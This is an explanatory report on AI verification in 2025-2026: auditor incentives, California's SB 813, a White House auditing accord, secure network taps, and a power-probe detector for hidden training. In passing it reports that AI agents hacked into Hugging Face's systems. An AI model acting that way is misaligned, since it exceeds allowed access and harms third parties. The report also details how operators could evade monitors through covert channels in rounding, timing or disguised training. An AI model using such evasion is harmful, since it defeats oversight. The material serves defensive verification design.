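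If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be lenient, because a strict one would lose customers to an easier one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could switch agencies. The problem might be worse in AI because there are so few customers. If a verifier has six equally large clients and gives one a failing result, it may lose a sixth of its income.

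A licence is supposed to counter this, because a verifier that is caught being lenient can lose all its business. Suppose that strictness costs a verifier *g* in lost profit, that losing its licence would cost it *L*, and that the chance of getting caught is *q*. Leniency pays if

*g* > *qL*

If strictness costs $1 million and a licence is worth $10 million, the authorities must catch at least one in ten lenient verifiers to make leniency unprofitable. Gujarat's reforms changed both sides of this inequality. Random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could gain by favouring a plant, and repeat measurements made false reports more likely to be discovered. If a licensing scheme has no rechecks, the chance of being caught, *q*, stays close to zero, at least until a failure becomes public.

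Supporters could also reply that a developer may want a verifier with a reputation for strictness, because an insurer, a large customer or a jury might give little weight to a certificate from a firm that passes everybody. This could work if insurers, customers and juries can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one. They would need to see the methods and some of the results, which again means publishing evidence that a developer wants to keep secret.

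### California's version

California adopted part of this plan. The first version of Senate Bill 813, in 2025, would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification by offering those with certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. The bill later changed a lot. The version that passed the state Senate by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026 was titled after a proposed AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. The final version gives the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The legislature passed it on 30 August and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. He also signed a companion bill that creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported.

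GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the act. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish what an organisation has to show to qualify as a verifier and the grounds on which it can lose that status. The deadline applies to the application rules and criteria, so the first verifier could be certified later, although Stan reported that the state has to certify verifiers by that date. The act itself appropriates no money for the work.

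Applicants will have to describe their tests, show that they have qualified staff, and be independent of the developer's management. The grounds for losing the designation include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

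The act's payment rules are much closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. A verifier may charge the developer it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out openly paying for a favorable result, but a developer could still pay this year's verifier in full and hire a more agreeable one next year, as a plant could with its auditors in Gujarat. The act does not require random assignment, central payment or repeat audits. The agency could write some of these into its criteria, but it has to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, and the companies might resist.

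Audits are voluntary under the act, which explicitly does not make them a condition of building or running an AI system in California. The promised legal benefit has also shrunk. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a passed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This protects victims better than the original defence would have and lets a court discount a lenient audit, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit. The legislature seems to have faced a trade-off, since a voluntary scheme has to offer something valuable, and the most valuable thing it could offer was protection from lawsuits.

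### Auditors by New Year's Eve

Three weeks after Newsom signed the California bills, Trump signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. The accord followed months of worry about AI agents hacking into other companies' systems, as happened to Hugging Face. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

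Each company that signed the accord on AI development agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether they worked. A committee of each company's board would read the internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it.

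The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement issued after the meeting. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its own team and hire an outside auditor to keep watch on the safety of its models, and to announce how it will introduce technical controls. It is to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is softer. Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the same January date to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for an auditor to finish an audit.

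Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before the standards for its controls are due. Fathom wants the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standards to be three separate organisations, but under the accord the company that builds the AI writes its own standards and hires the tester. Its auditor can say whether the company follows its own rules, but may have trouble saying whether those rules are any good.

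None of the published deadlines concerns auditors' qualifications, what they may see, or whether the public will be able to read their findings. California's criteria might have helped with qualifications, but they are not due for another year. METR would be an obvious candidate for the work, but companies are supposed to hire their auditors, and METR's policy is to take no payment for assessments. If it keeps that policy, the companies will have to hire other auditors.

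Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord goes further than California's act in one respect, since six named companies have promised to hire auditors by a fixed date, whereas the act doesn't require any developer to hire one. The promise also creates paying customers for AI audits, which years of donations had not done. These customers will choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial, and no regulator will check the auditors' findings afterwards.

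## Small engineering teams and instruments outside the chip, 2025 to 2026

An auditor under Trump's accord will depend on what the developer chooses to show. A device on a data centre's cables could give an outsider evidence that doesn't come from the developer's records. In 2025 and 2026 a few small teams, several funded by donors, began to design and build such devices. They focused on network taps and current probes, which need no change to the chip.

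### Forty people in Berkeley

The Future of Life Institute, one of the donors in the 2024 grant round, brought about 40 people to Berkeley, California, for two days to agree on what to build. Cankaya, who attended for the training programme MATS, called it the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. Cankaya gave no date, but the workshop probably took place around February 2026, because LessWrong's *Verification*, a page listing forum posts on the subject, showed the workshop report as four months old in mid-June that year.

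Cankaya names only some of the participants, and none of those came from a chipmaker or a leading AI developer. The named participants include two people from the institute, two from the anti-tampering company TamperSec and one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. James Petrie, the lead author of the flexHEG report, attended for the institute.

The group mostly agreed on a minimal design. The operator of a data centre declares its workloads. The verifier checks the declaration with devices that engineers can add to an existing data centre, and with a separate cluster of chips that reruns samples and can send out very little information. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. In June, Cankaya and colleagues published a detailed version of one of these devices, a tap that they call a Secure Gateway Device.

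### From a customer's question to the sealed cluster

Suppose a customer sends an encrypted question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. A gateway at the edge of the network decrypts the question, which then passes through the tap on its way to the chips. The answer takes the same route back. The chips must have no other connection to the outside world.

Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with technical fields, some of which the sender can fill in freely. An operator could use these fields to smuggle out information, so the tap overwrites them with random numbers. But whoever chose the random numbers could also hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. The prover's machine picks a number *a* and the verifier's machine picks a number *b*. Each machine first sends a commitment, which fixes its number without revealing it, and then both reveal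 their numbers. The tap uses

*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*

where ⊕ compares the numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If at least one side picked at random, *r* is random too, and neither side can steer it.

Timing can also carry a message, so the tap holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

A processor that the verifier trusts then hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier along an optical fibre. The processor might send more than hashes, so a passive splitter, which divides a beam of light without electronics, gives the prover a copy of everything on the fibre. The prover can recompute the hashes and compare them with this copy. The prover also controls a device that resends the hashes on a regular schedule, and another splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't changed them.

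When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the operator loads the matching data into the sealed cluster. The operator also loads whatever an exact rerun needs, such as the software versions, the random seeds and a list of the requests the chips processed together. Even if the results match, somebody must still decide whether the agreement allowed that work. Cankaya and colleagues leave that question to others.

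### What could still get out

The largest known leak is in the model's own answers, where an operator can hide information in the small rounding differences that a checker tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For a data centre with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

A one-terabyte model, or 8 trillion bits, would take 200,000 seconds to leak, or about 2.3 days. This is a worst case in which every chip runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. The team calculated that an operator could send only about 1,000 bits a day through the pattern of equipment failures.

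Exact reruns would close the larger leak. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many inference systems already give identical results if the hardware, the software and the group of requests stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed. The verifier would still need either the same type of chip as the operator or a program that imitates that chip's rounding.

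Even exact reruns would leave other gaps. The tap doesn't limit what an operator sends in, and a very short result of secret work might be valuable enough to smuggle out slowly. Radio signals or power lines could carry information past the tap, and the prover controls the building. The Berkeley participants also worried about moving secret data into the sealed cluster. A flaw in the cluster could expose the customers' data and model weights that the hashes protect.

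Cankaya and colleagues had tested the tap only in simulation. Their program handled 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, about 2,600 times as much. Other engineers have built network hardware that cleans headers at the higher speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. No one has tested all these pieces together against skilled attackers, and the team asks for specialists to attempt it.

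### Why stay outside the chip?

Distrust between states seems to have shaped the design most. A team limited only by money or lack of access to a chipmaker's designs could have proposed an ordinary tap with one processor that both sides trust. The joint random numbers and the splitters on both sides of the hash link make sense only if each side suspects the other's hardware. They also complicate the device, so the team is unlikely to have added them for convenience.

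But the distrust came partly from the funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had asked in 2024 for protection against state-level attackers, and the Future of Life Institute called the Berkeley workshop to prepare for international agreements. Phala's customers, who buy private access to AI models, are content to trust Nvidia. The donors chose to fund tools for states that trust nobody and are harder to satisfy, and an engineer building for such states has good technical reasons to avoid the chip.

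Low cost mattered more to the decision to start building. Cankaya reports that "a key driver" of the participants' interest in engineering was that small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts could be nearly representative of a treaty system. A demonstration needs only a tap and two servers, one that runs a model and one that checks the work. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. The open question at Berkeley was which parts to buy. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, while FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after purchase, offer better security.

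Off-the-shelf parts are also faster to deploy. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can fit taps to any AI data centre, which they can't do with on-chip mechanisms. Taps would have this advantage even for a team with full access to Nvidia's designs, because millions of chips already in use lack the new features.

The inability to change a chipmaker's silicon doesn't by itself explain the shift from modules around the chip to devices elsewhere in the data centre. The people who designed flexHEGs in 2024 and 2025 had no more access to the silicon than the tap's designers, yet they proposed a sealed module around the chip. Petrie worked on that module and then took part in a workshop that favoured devices elsewhere, although access hadn't changed between the two projects. Lack of access probably mattered more as people moved from reports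 to prototypes, because they could design a module on paper but needed suitable hardware to test it.

### Two pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in Sheffield, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) lists separate work on hashing packets, analysing power use, designing taps and wiping memory. The pilot's recomputation uses DiFR, a method for checking inference when two machines don't produce exactly the same numbers. The checker reruns a request with the same random seed and measures how far the original answer differs from the rerun. This makes the pilot practical on existing software, but the checker must still tolerate some differences, and an operator could hide information in them.

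The pilot checks only inference, which is easier to check than training because each answer depends on a fixed model and a limited input. A checker can therefore rerun one answer without repeating everything before it. Training changes the model at every step, so the checker would need saved checkpoints, as in Shavit's scheme.

Lucid Computing, the start-up that sells attestation, runs a testbed of H100 server racks inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team attacks the verification mechanisms. According to Amodo, the red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, "negative findings included". This is a much stronger position than METR had at OpenAI. Giving up control of the test plan is a significant concession for Lucid, because a start-up normally has reason to hide a failed test from its customers.

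The arrangement's value will depend on details that Amodo's article leaves out, including which government pays and whether Lucid can end the tests. The article also reports no findings from the red team. Lucid can withstand some bad findings if its income comes mainly from certificates for cooperative customers, who don't need protection against a state. The promise to publish would be harder to keep if a failure affected those certificates.

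### Catching hidden training from a power cable

Kimpson, of the University of Melbourne, clamped a probe around a cable supplying power to one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million weights. It alternated between permitted activity, which meant answering requests or sitting idle, and training the model, either openly or in disguise.

Earlier researchers had taught a program to distinguish training from inference by giving it examples of both. Such a program can miss training disguised in a way its examples didn't include. Gargiulo and Kulp's main detector caught only 48% to 88% of one unfamiliar kind of disguised training, although adding a test for weight updates raised this to at least 98%. Kimpson instead built a detector that learns only from permitted work and flags anything that differs from it.

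The detector divides the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of the current in each. It learns from recordings of permitted work which combinations of features are normal. It then scores how unusual each new window is and flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of permitted work exceeded it. The detector raises an alarm only if it flags three out of five consecutive windows.

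The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson scattered 192 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among permitted inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the detector caught the other 188. An alarm was already active when 47 of these began. The other 141 set off a new alarm after a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

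The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This sounds better than it is, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and answered requests for only 0.475 hours, about 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but such a short test can't exclude a fairly high rate. If nothing happens in *E* hours, the 95% upper limit on the hourly rate is about

3 / *E* = 3 / 0.475 ≈ 6.3

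The true rate for a busy chip could therefore be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only chips that set off many, since training a large model takes weeks. But Kimpson tested only one chip with one small model, and didn't test one probe on several chips at once.

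The detector also reacts to harmless undeclared work. When the chip ran ordinary calculations that had nothing to do with AI, its alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

The method's weakest point is the recording of permitted work, where some mistakes are invisible. When Kimpson left out idle time altogether, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip stood idle, which any verifier would notice. But when the detector learned only from a chip generating answers, and the recording that set the threshold included idle time, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

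Secret training during the recording can cause a similar failure. A verifier can test for this by running known training and checking that the detector flags it. In this test, the detector that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, which exposed the failure. But with some corrupted recordings, the detector caught undisguised training and missed a well-disguised run, so the test has to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as a cheater's would.

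Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a related problem. Before they can compare a warhead with a template, someone has to show that the template came from a real warhead. For the current probe, an inspector would have to witness the recording, and one visit may not be enough. In a smaller check, a detector trained on about four minutes of inference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

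The probe and the tap may work better together. Kimpson reports from related work with Mauricio Baker and another researcher that power readings put a much tighter limit on how much computing could be hidden if the verifier can also rerun the declared work. The verifier would use the tap's records for that rerun and the probe to look for activity that produced no traffic.

### Who does the work and who pays

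| Project | People | Known support | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Gateway Device | Cankaya and colleagues | Affiliations include MATS, the nonprofit SaferAI and an Oxford laboratory | Design and partial simulation |
| Recomputation pilot | Amodo | $1.2 million in general support from the 2024 donor round; Amodo names no funder for the pilot itself | Under construction |
| Adversarial testbed | Lucid and an outside red team | An unnamed government funds the red team; Lucid also has private investors | In operation |
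| Current probe | Kimpson | MATS supported the research; Amodo provided the chip and sensors | Results published in November |

Amodo appears twice in the table because it also hosts chips, with sensors attached, for other researchers. This saves a mathematician from buying and wiring up a server. Hosting gives the company an interest in good results, but Kimpson published the recordings and the analysis code, so a sceptic can repeat the analysis.

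Tom Milton, who runs Amodo and blogs as tomsmilton, estimated in August 2026 that only about 15 engineers in the world worked full-time on AI verification. Milton counted fewer than a dozen projects, and fewer than three of them had more than five full-time staff. Milton also estimated that total spending so far on technical work aimed at international coordination was less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million.

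Milton was asking the British government to invest in the field and argued that a £10 million project would immediately put Britain in the lead. A low estimate of past spending helps that argument, but the known grants are consistent with Milton's estimate. The $4.1 million from the 2024 round is roughly £3 million, about a fifth of Milton's upper figure. The headcount depends more on who is counted. Lucid alone had about 15 employees in November, so Milton presumably left out people who work on commercial products. After the Berkeley workshop, Cankaya also described the field as tiny and short of talent and money, but gave no headcount.

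Many more people are interested in AI verification than work on it full-time. On 17 May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in San Francisco, held alongside a major academic conference on computer security. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety hosted the workshop. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the day, shows Longview's logo beside the hosts' logos, which suggests Longview helped pay for the event.

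The programme for *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists 11 speakers. Seven worked at universities, two at the nonprofits RAND and AVERI, one at Anthropic and one at the donor organisation Coefficient Giving. None worked for a chipmaker or a government. The organisers invited philanthropic funders, so researchers could meet people who might pay for their next project.

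Members of this larger group also discussed confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs and mathematical proofs that software is correct, and had not settled on instruments outside the chip. They gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, because it seemed feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic had promised a prototype that would sign a model's answers to show which weights produced them. Developers have their own reason to want this, since it could reveal that an employee or intruder had tampered with the model. For rival states, FAR.AI's account favours adding outside measurements to attestation.

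Almost all the money on offer afterwards came from nonprofits and donors. The organisers invited applications for quick research grants by 8 June. Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people who wanted to found or join organisations in the field. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding a funder. Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes, so researchers who wanted to leave a university had a few places to go.

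The Berkeley design would also need engineers from the other state, because each state has to supply processors that it trusts and check what the other's processors send. The Berkeley participants discussed how to involve Chinese researchers, but Cankaya reports that they found essentially nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties.

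## Calls for governments to build the tools, and the limits secrecy sets, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support the kind of work that a few small teams had begun. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. The signatories warned that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down deliberately, and asked for an international effort to develop them, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

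OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the breach seemed to have caused alarm inside the companies. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. That evening Andrew Trask counted 546 names from Anthropic (about 10% of its employees on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%), according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures in all.

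### Why rivals want a tool that none will pay for

The signatories argue that one company or country can't slow development by itself, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each does better individually by not cooperating. Everyone may be safer if all the developers slow down, but a developer that slows alone may lose its customers and its lead.

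Paying for the tools can be a similar problem. Suppose a verification tool costs 6 units to build and would be worth 4 units to each of two rivals, A and B, whoever pays for it. If both pay, they split the cost.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| A does not pay | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

A and B each do better by not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody builds the tool, even though it is worth 8 units in total and costs 6. A government could solve this by paying for the tool out of taxes or by making every company contribute.

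But the real costs are small. Tom Milton, the head of Amodo, puts the cost of a leading project at £10 million on his blog, tomsmilton. That is less than £1,000 for each of OpenAI's roughly 10,500 employees on LinkedIn. If the tool in the example cost 2 units instead of 6, A would be 2 units better off paying for it alone than going without. A might still wait, hoping B would pay first. Milton blames this kind of waiting, which he calls the bystander effect, and the difficulty of moving first.

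The companies may also doubt that anybody will ever use the tool. It has little value for pacing AI development unless there is an agreement to check, and companies can't sign a treaty. If the chance of an agreement is one in four, the expected value of the tool to each company falls from 4 units to 1, which is less than even the lower cost. Companies might also break competition law by agreeing to slow down together, a problem that the OpenAI employee Geoff Penington raised when he signed. Besides sharing the cost, a government can therefore also make the tool a better investment for everybody else by showing that it wants an agreement.

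### What the companies offered

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other developers and the open-source community. Anthropic pointed to its June research on AI systems that improve themselves. According to Axios, that research made Anthropic the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Neither company promised money or staff in its endorsement.

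OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording of the employees' request. A critic could reasonably say that a company with thousands of engineers was passing on its responsibility by helping to ask the government to take charge of an engineering problem.

Some evidence supports that reading. Developers could lend a rack of chips to a pilot project, or publish how they divide their computing power between research and customers, without waiting for the US government. They could also say which claims about AI development are most important to verify. Amodo wrote after the statement that it needed companies and governments to tell it this. Milton also argues that one American developer could slow the field considerably by slowing down alone, so competition may be a weaker excuse than the signatories suggest.

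In the companies' defence, no developer can send inspectors into a rival's data centre, let alone a Chinese one. Nolan reports that, according to experts, the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules. Amodei could not offer that to OpenAI, however much money Anthropic spent. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy praised the statement because it asks the government for something the companies can't do on their own. This defence is convincing for inspections and treaties, but much weaker for prototypes, which small teams were already building with a few million dollars from donors. Anthropic had at least promised one prototype of its own in May, for signing a model's answers.

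In comments that thezvi reproduces, Nate Soares of MIRI called the wording too soft for a technology that many experts think could destroy civilisation. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain an AI system that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, governments would need to verify a halt rather than a slower pace. A halt would be simpler to verify in one respect, because an inspector could check that most of the chips are switched off without having to work out what kind of research they are used for.

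### What only a state can supply

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists things the US government has that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, secure computing facilities, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. The list suits OpenAI, which would like the government to lead, but most of it is hard to dispute.

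The government can also give orders. According to Nolan, in the two months before the statement the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. It didn't need a verification tool to do this, because it had power over the companies and could see their products.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, argues that the US could order its own companies to slow down immediately, with almost no preparation. The simplest rule would make them use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

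Someone would have to check that the safety research was really about safety, which is often unclear even to the people doing it. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of that research, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used the 25% to improve its models would then be doing research that all its competitors could use. The auditor would only have to check that the company had published the work, not decide what it was for.

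The group also considered letting companies use AI in their research only if the model was at least nine months old. Auditors would then have to look at what the models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Another option was a legal limit on each company's estimated risk, which would let regulators respond to the actual danger but leave much more to their judgement. An official who disliked a company could raise its risk estimate, whereas a fixed share of computing power applies equally to everyone. This gives companies their own reason to prefer rules that outsiders can check.

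The group thinks auditors working inside the companies would be enough for all these rules within the US, as long as the government enforced the results. Creating an agency that could compel audits might require an act of Congress. Better hardware would be useful but not essential, since a company facing possible severe penalties is unlikely to physically tamper with the chips in its own data centres.

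A foreign government might do that, or interfere with the factory that supplies the chips. For agreements between states, the group therefore wants hardware checks, such as network taps, and early steps to limit "dark compute", the chips an agreement doesn't cover. It warns that without such preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other. The statement's complaint about missing tools is therefore more persuasive for an international slowdown than for an American one. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, so a US-only slowdown could not last much longer than that.

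An international slowdown needs treaty authority as well as equipment. A government can bind all the companies on its territory, including those that would never have agreed, while a company acting alone can invite foreign inspectors into its data centre and withdraw the invitation a month later. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that the US and China would be enough to begin with, because many other countries would follow them. Each government would still have to let the other's inspectors or instruments into some of its most valuable buildings.

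States also have the best attackers. A tap for a treaty has to withstand attackers who can recruit an employee, replace a part during delivery, or spend months on a single device. Some academics and security firms can do parts of this, but few have practised all of it together against real targets. Milton points to the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, as a source of this skill.

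### What secrecy costs

People with this skill usually learned it in secret work, which makes it hard for them to report the flaws they find. Suppose government specialists defeat a network tap with a technique their colleagues also use for spying. If they publish the weakness, the builders can fix it, but foreign governments learn the technique. If they tell only the builders, other teams may repeat the flaw. If they tell nobody, the builders may believe the tap passed the test.

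The problem is worse when rival states test the same device separately. Suppose each has an independent 60% chance of finding a particular flaw. There is a 36% chance that both find it (0.6 × 0.6) and a 16% chance that neither does (0.4 × 0.4). In the remaining 48% of cases, only one state knows about the flaw.

That state can report the flaw or keep it secret so it can cheat later. Reporting it gives up the chance to cheat, but keeping it secret is risky because the other state might find the same flaw after both have installed the device. A government that mainly wants to restrain its rival would probably report the flaw, while one that plans to cheat would not, so neither side can treat the other's silence as strong evidence that the device is sound.

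A classified programme can also exclude the foreign partners whose trust it is supposed to earn. If American experts tested a tap in a classified laboratory and announced that it was secure, the Chinese government would have no reason to believe them. Letting Chinese engineers watch would be more convincing, but would also show them how American experts attack a system. Secrecy caused a similar problem after the nuclear experiment of 1988, when the US withheld a measurement that outside scientists needed to check their formulas. Even friendly governments don't automatically share this kind of work.

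Developers fear a different leak, the theft of a model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights file has the model, and a verification device needs some access to the system that holds it. Cankaya reports that participants at the Berkeley workshop found a possible conflict with Security Level 5, the strictest level in a proposed scheme for protecting AI models from thieves, including states. The conflict concerned encrypted network traffic, because the tap has to record what passes through the cable, while encryption protects that data from anyone listening there. The participants discussed ways around this.

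The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against foreign states. Weak defences give a company good reason to keep out a device that another government helped to build. But they also mean that a foreign intelligence service may already be able to steal the model, in which case a well-designed tap adds less danger than the company fears.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted that even basic facts, such as a data centre's location or capacity, could reveal other strategic information. Its brief describes several ways to limit what a verifier learns. Tamper-detecting meters could measure a chip's energy use and communication without access to its calculations, but the verifier would then learn little about the work. States could also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for the most sensitive checks. Neither side would have to send its secrets to a building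 the other controlled, but both would need to trust the centre's locks, its staff and everything that entered or left.

According to the brief, much of the engineering needed for hardware verification is also needed to protect models from theft. A sealed enclosure that stops an operator from altering a chip's records could also stop a spy from reading its memory. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to pay for this shared work, whatever happens to the treaty.

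### Public design and secret attacks

Open development has a clear advantage for a treaty because rival governments can study the same drawings and build their own copies. Outsiders can also point out mistakes early, when they are easier to fix. But published drawings help attackers too, and volunteers are unlikely to try everything a major intelligence agency would. Closed red-teaming brings in better attackers, but the public learns little beyond their conclusions.

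Milton proposes that engineers do the early development in public, and that people with experience of attacking and defending states' systems do the red-teaming. He wants the UK AI Security Institute to begin by reviewing existing projects, including Amodo's own pilot for checking inference. The institute's staff could also try to disguise training as inference, or the reverse, to test whether the pilot could detect this. This would require no grant to an outside group. Milton thinks it could lead to the first public paper on such schemes with a government collaborator.

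Later steps would cost more. Milton wants the institute to set up a verification team, give grants to new groups, and host joint experiments with companies and other governments. The experiments could use British public computing facilities or the data centres in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for AI infrastructure.

Combining a public design with a secret red team makes sense for an early prototype, which contains no state secrets. But Milton does not explain who would decide what to publish if the team breaks the design. One answer is to publish negative findings, as the government-funded red team at Lucid's testbed does, though this may be harder for a team whose best attack is classified. Another is to let each government reject a design without explaining why. This would reveal that a flaw might exist while keeping the method of attack secret, but it would also let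 a government that didn't want a treaty keep rejecting designs indefinitely.

Milton argues to British ministers that early investment would give Britain economic and diplomatic leverage, perhaps including companies whose equipment ends up in every AI data centre in the world. These private benefits are a good answer to the bystander problem, because they would give Britain a reason to pay even if others benefited too. But a Chinese official may be less willing to install British equipment after reading that it is meant to give Britain leverage. Britain's best argument for being neutral is that it doesn't train leading models of its own, a point Milton makes for another purpose.

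### Government budgets and government statements

The British government has spent money on work related to AI verification, mostly for other purposes. ARIA, the research agency that commissioned the flexHEG report, has two relevant programmes with a combined budget of about £109 million. That is at least seven times Milton's estimate of all past spending on technical verification work for international coordination.

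The larger programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, has £59 million to pay for tools that let AI agents prove mathematically that software and control systems behave as intended. In 2026 it shifted towards cybersecurity and offered money to teams that would build critical components and prove them correct, or try to attack them. A network tap could benefit from software proved correct in this way, but the programme is meant to make software correct, not to find out what a data centre is running.

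Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the flexHEG design, directs the programme, and David Dalrymple, who conceived it, is its technical adviser. Both argued for building verification into AI hardware in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which they wrote in a personal capacity. Two of the idea's best-known supporters have thus run a large public programme that mainly pays for something else. An agency's approved purpose seems to influence its spending more than its staff's personal views do, although ARIA did pay for the flexHEG report.

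The other programme, ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, has nearly £50 million and is meant to help AI agents deal with one another securely. For example, one company's agent might need to negotiate with another's without revealing its own company's private data. ARIA is working with Amodo Design, Andon Labs and BT6 to build a testing arena where teams will attack and defend such systems. It should open in early 2027.

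This work overlaps with AI verification more than its purpose suggests. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* confirms that research on tamper-resistant hardware is eligible for funding. The programme's founding document, also called *Scaling Trust*, lists proof that a machine has erased its memory among the promises agents might need to make. Amodo is developing memory wipes for data-centre verification, where an inspector could use one to make sure that a chip wasn't holding a hidden model before a test began. But ARIA's document treats secure hardware as a way to open new markets, and accepts its weaker guarantees for low-value deals. A device that protects a small purchase between two agents may be useless against a government that can attack it in a laboratory.

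The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announces £120 million for companies to design, develop and test new chips, including at least £20 million to expand a laboratory run by ARIA and an organisation called CommonAI. The stated aims are commercial, but the money could matter for verification because researchers outside Nvidia have rarely been able to change a chip's design. A government that pays for a new chip is well placed to ask for a verification feature before the design is final.

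The UK AI Security Institute has the staff and relationships for the work Milton describes. But it was funded to test models, and Milton's August request suggests that it had no verification team then.

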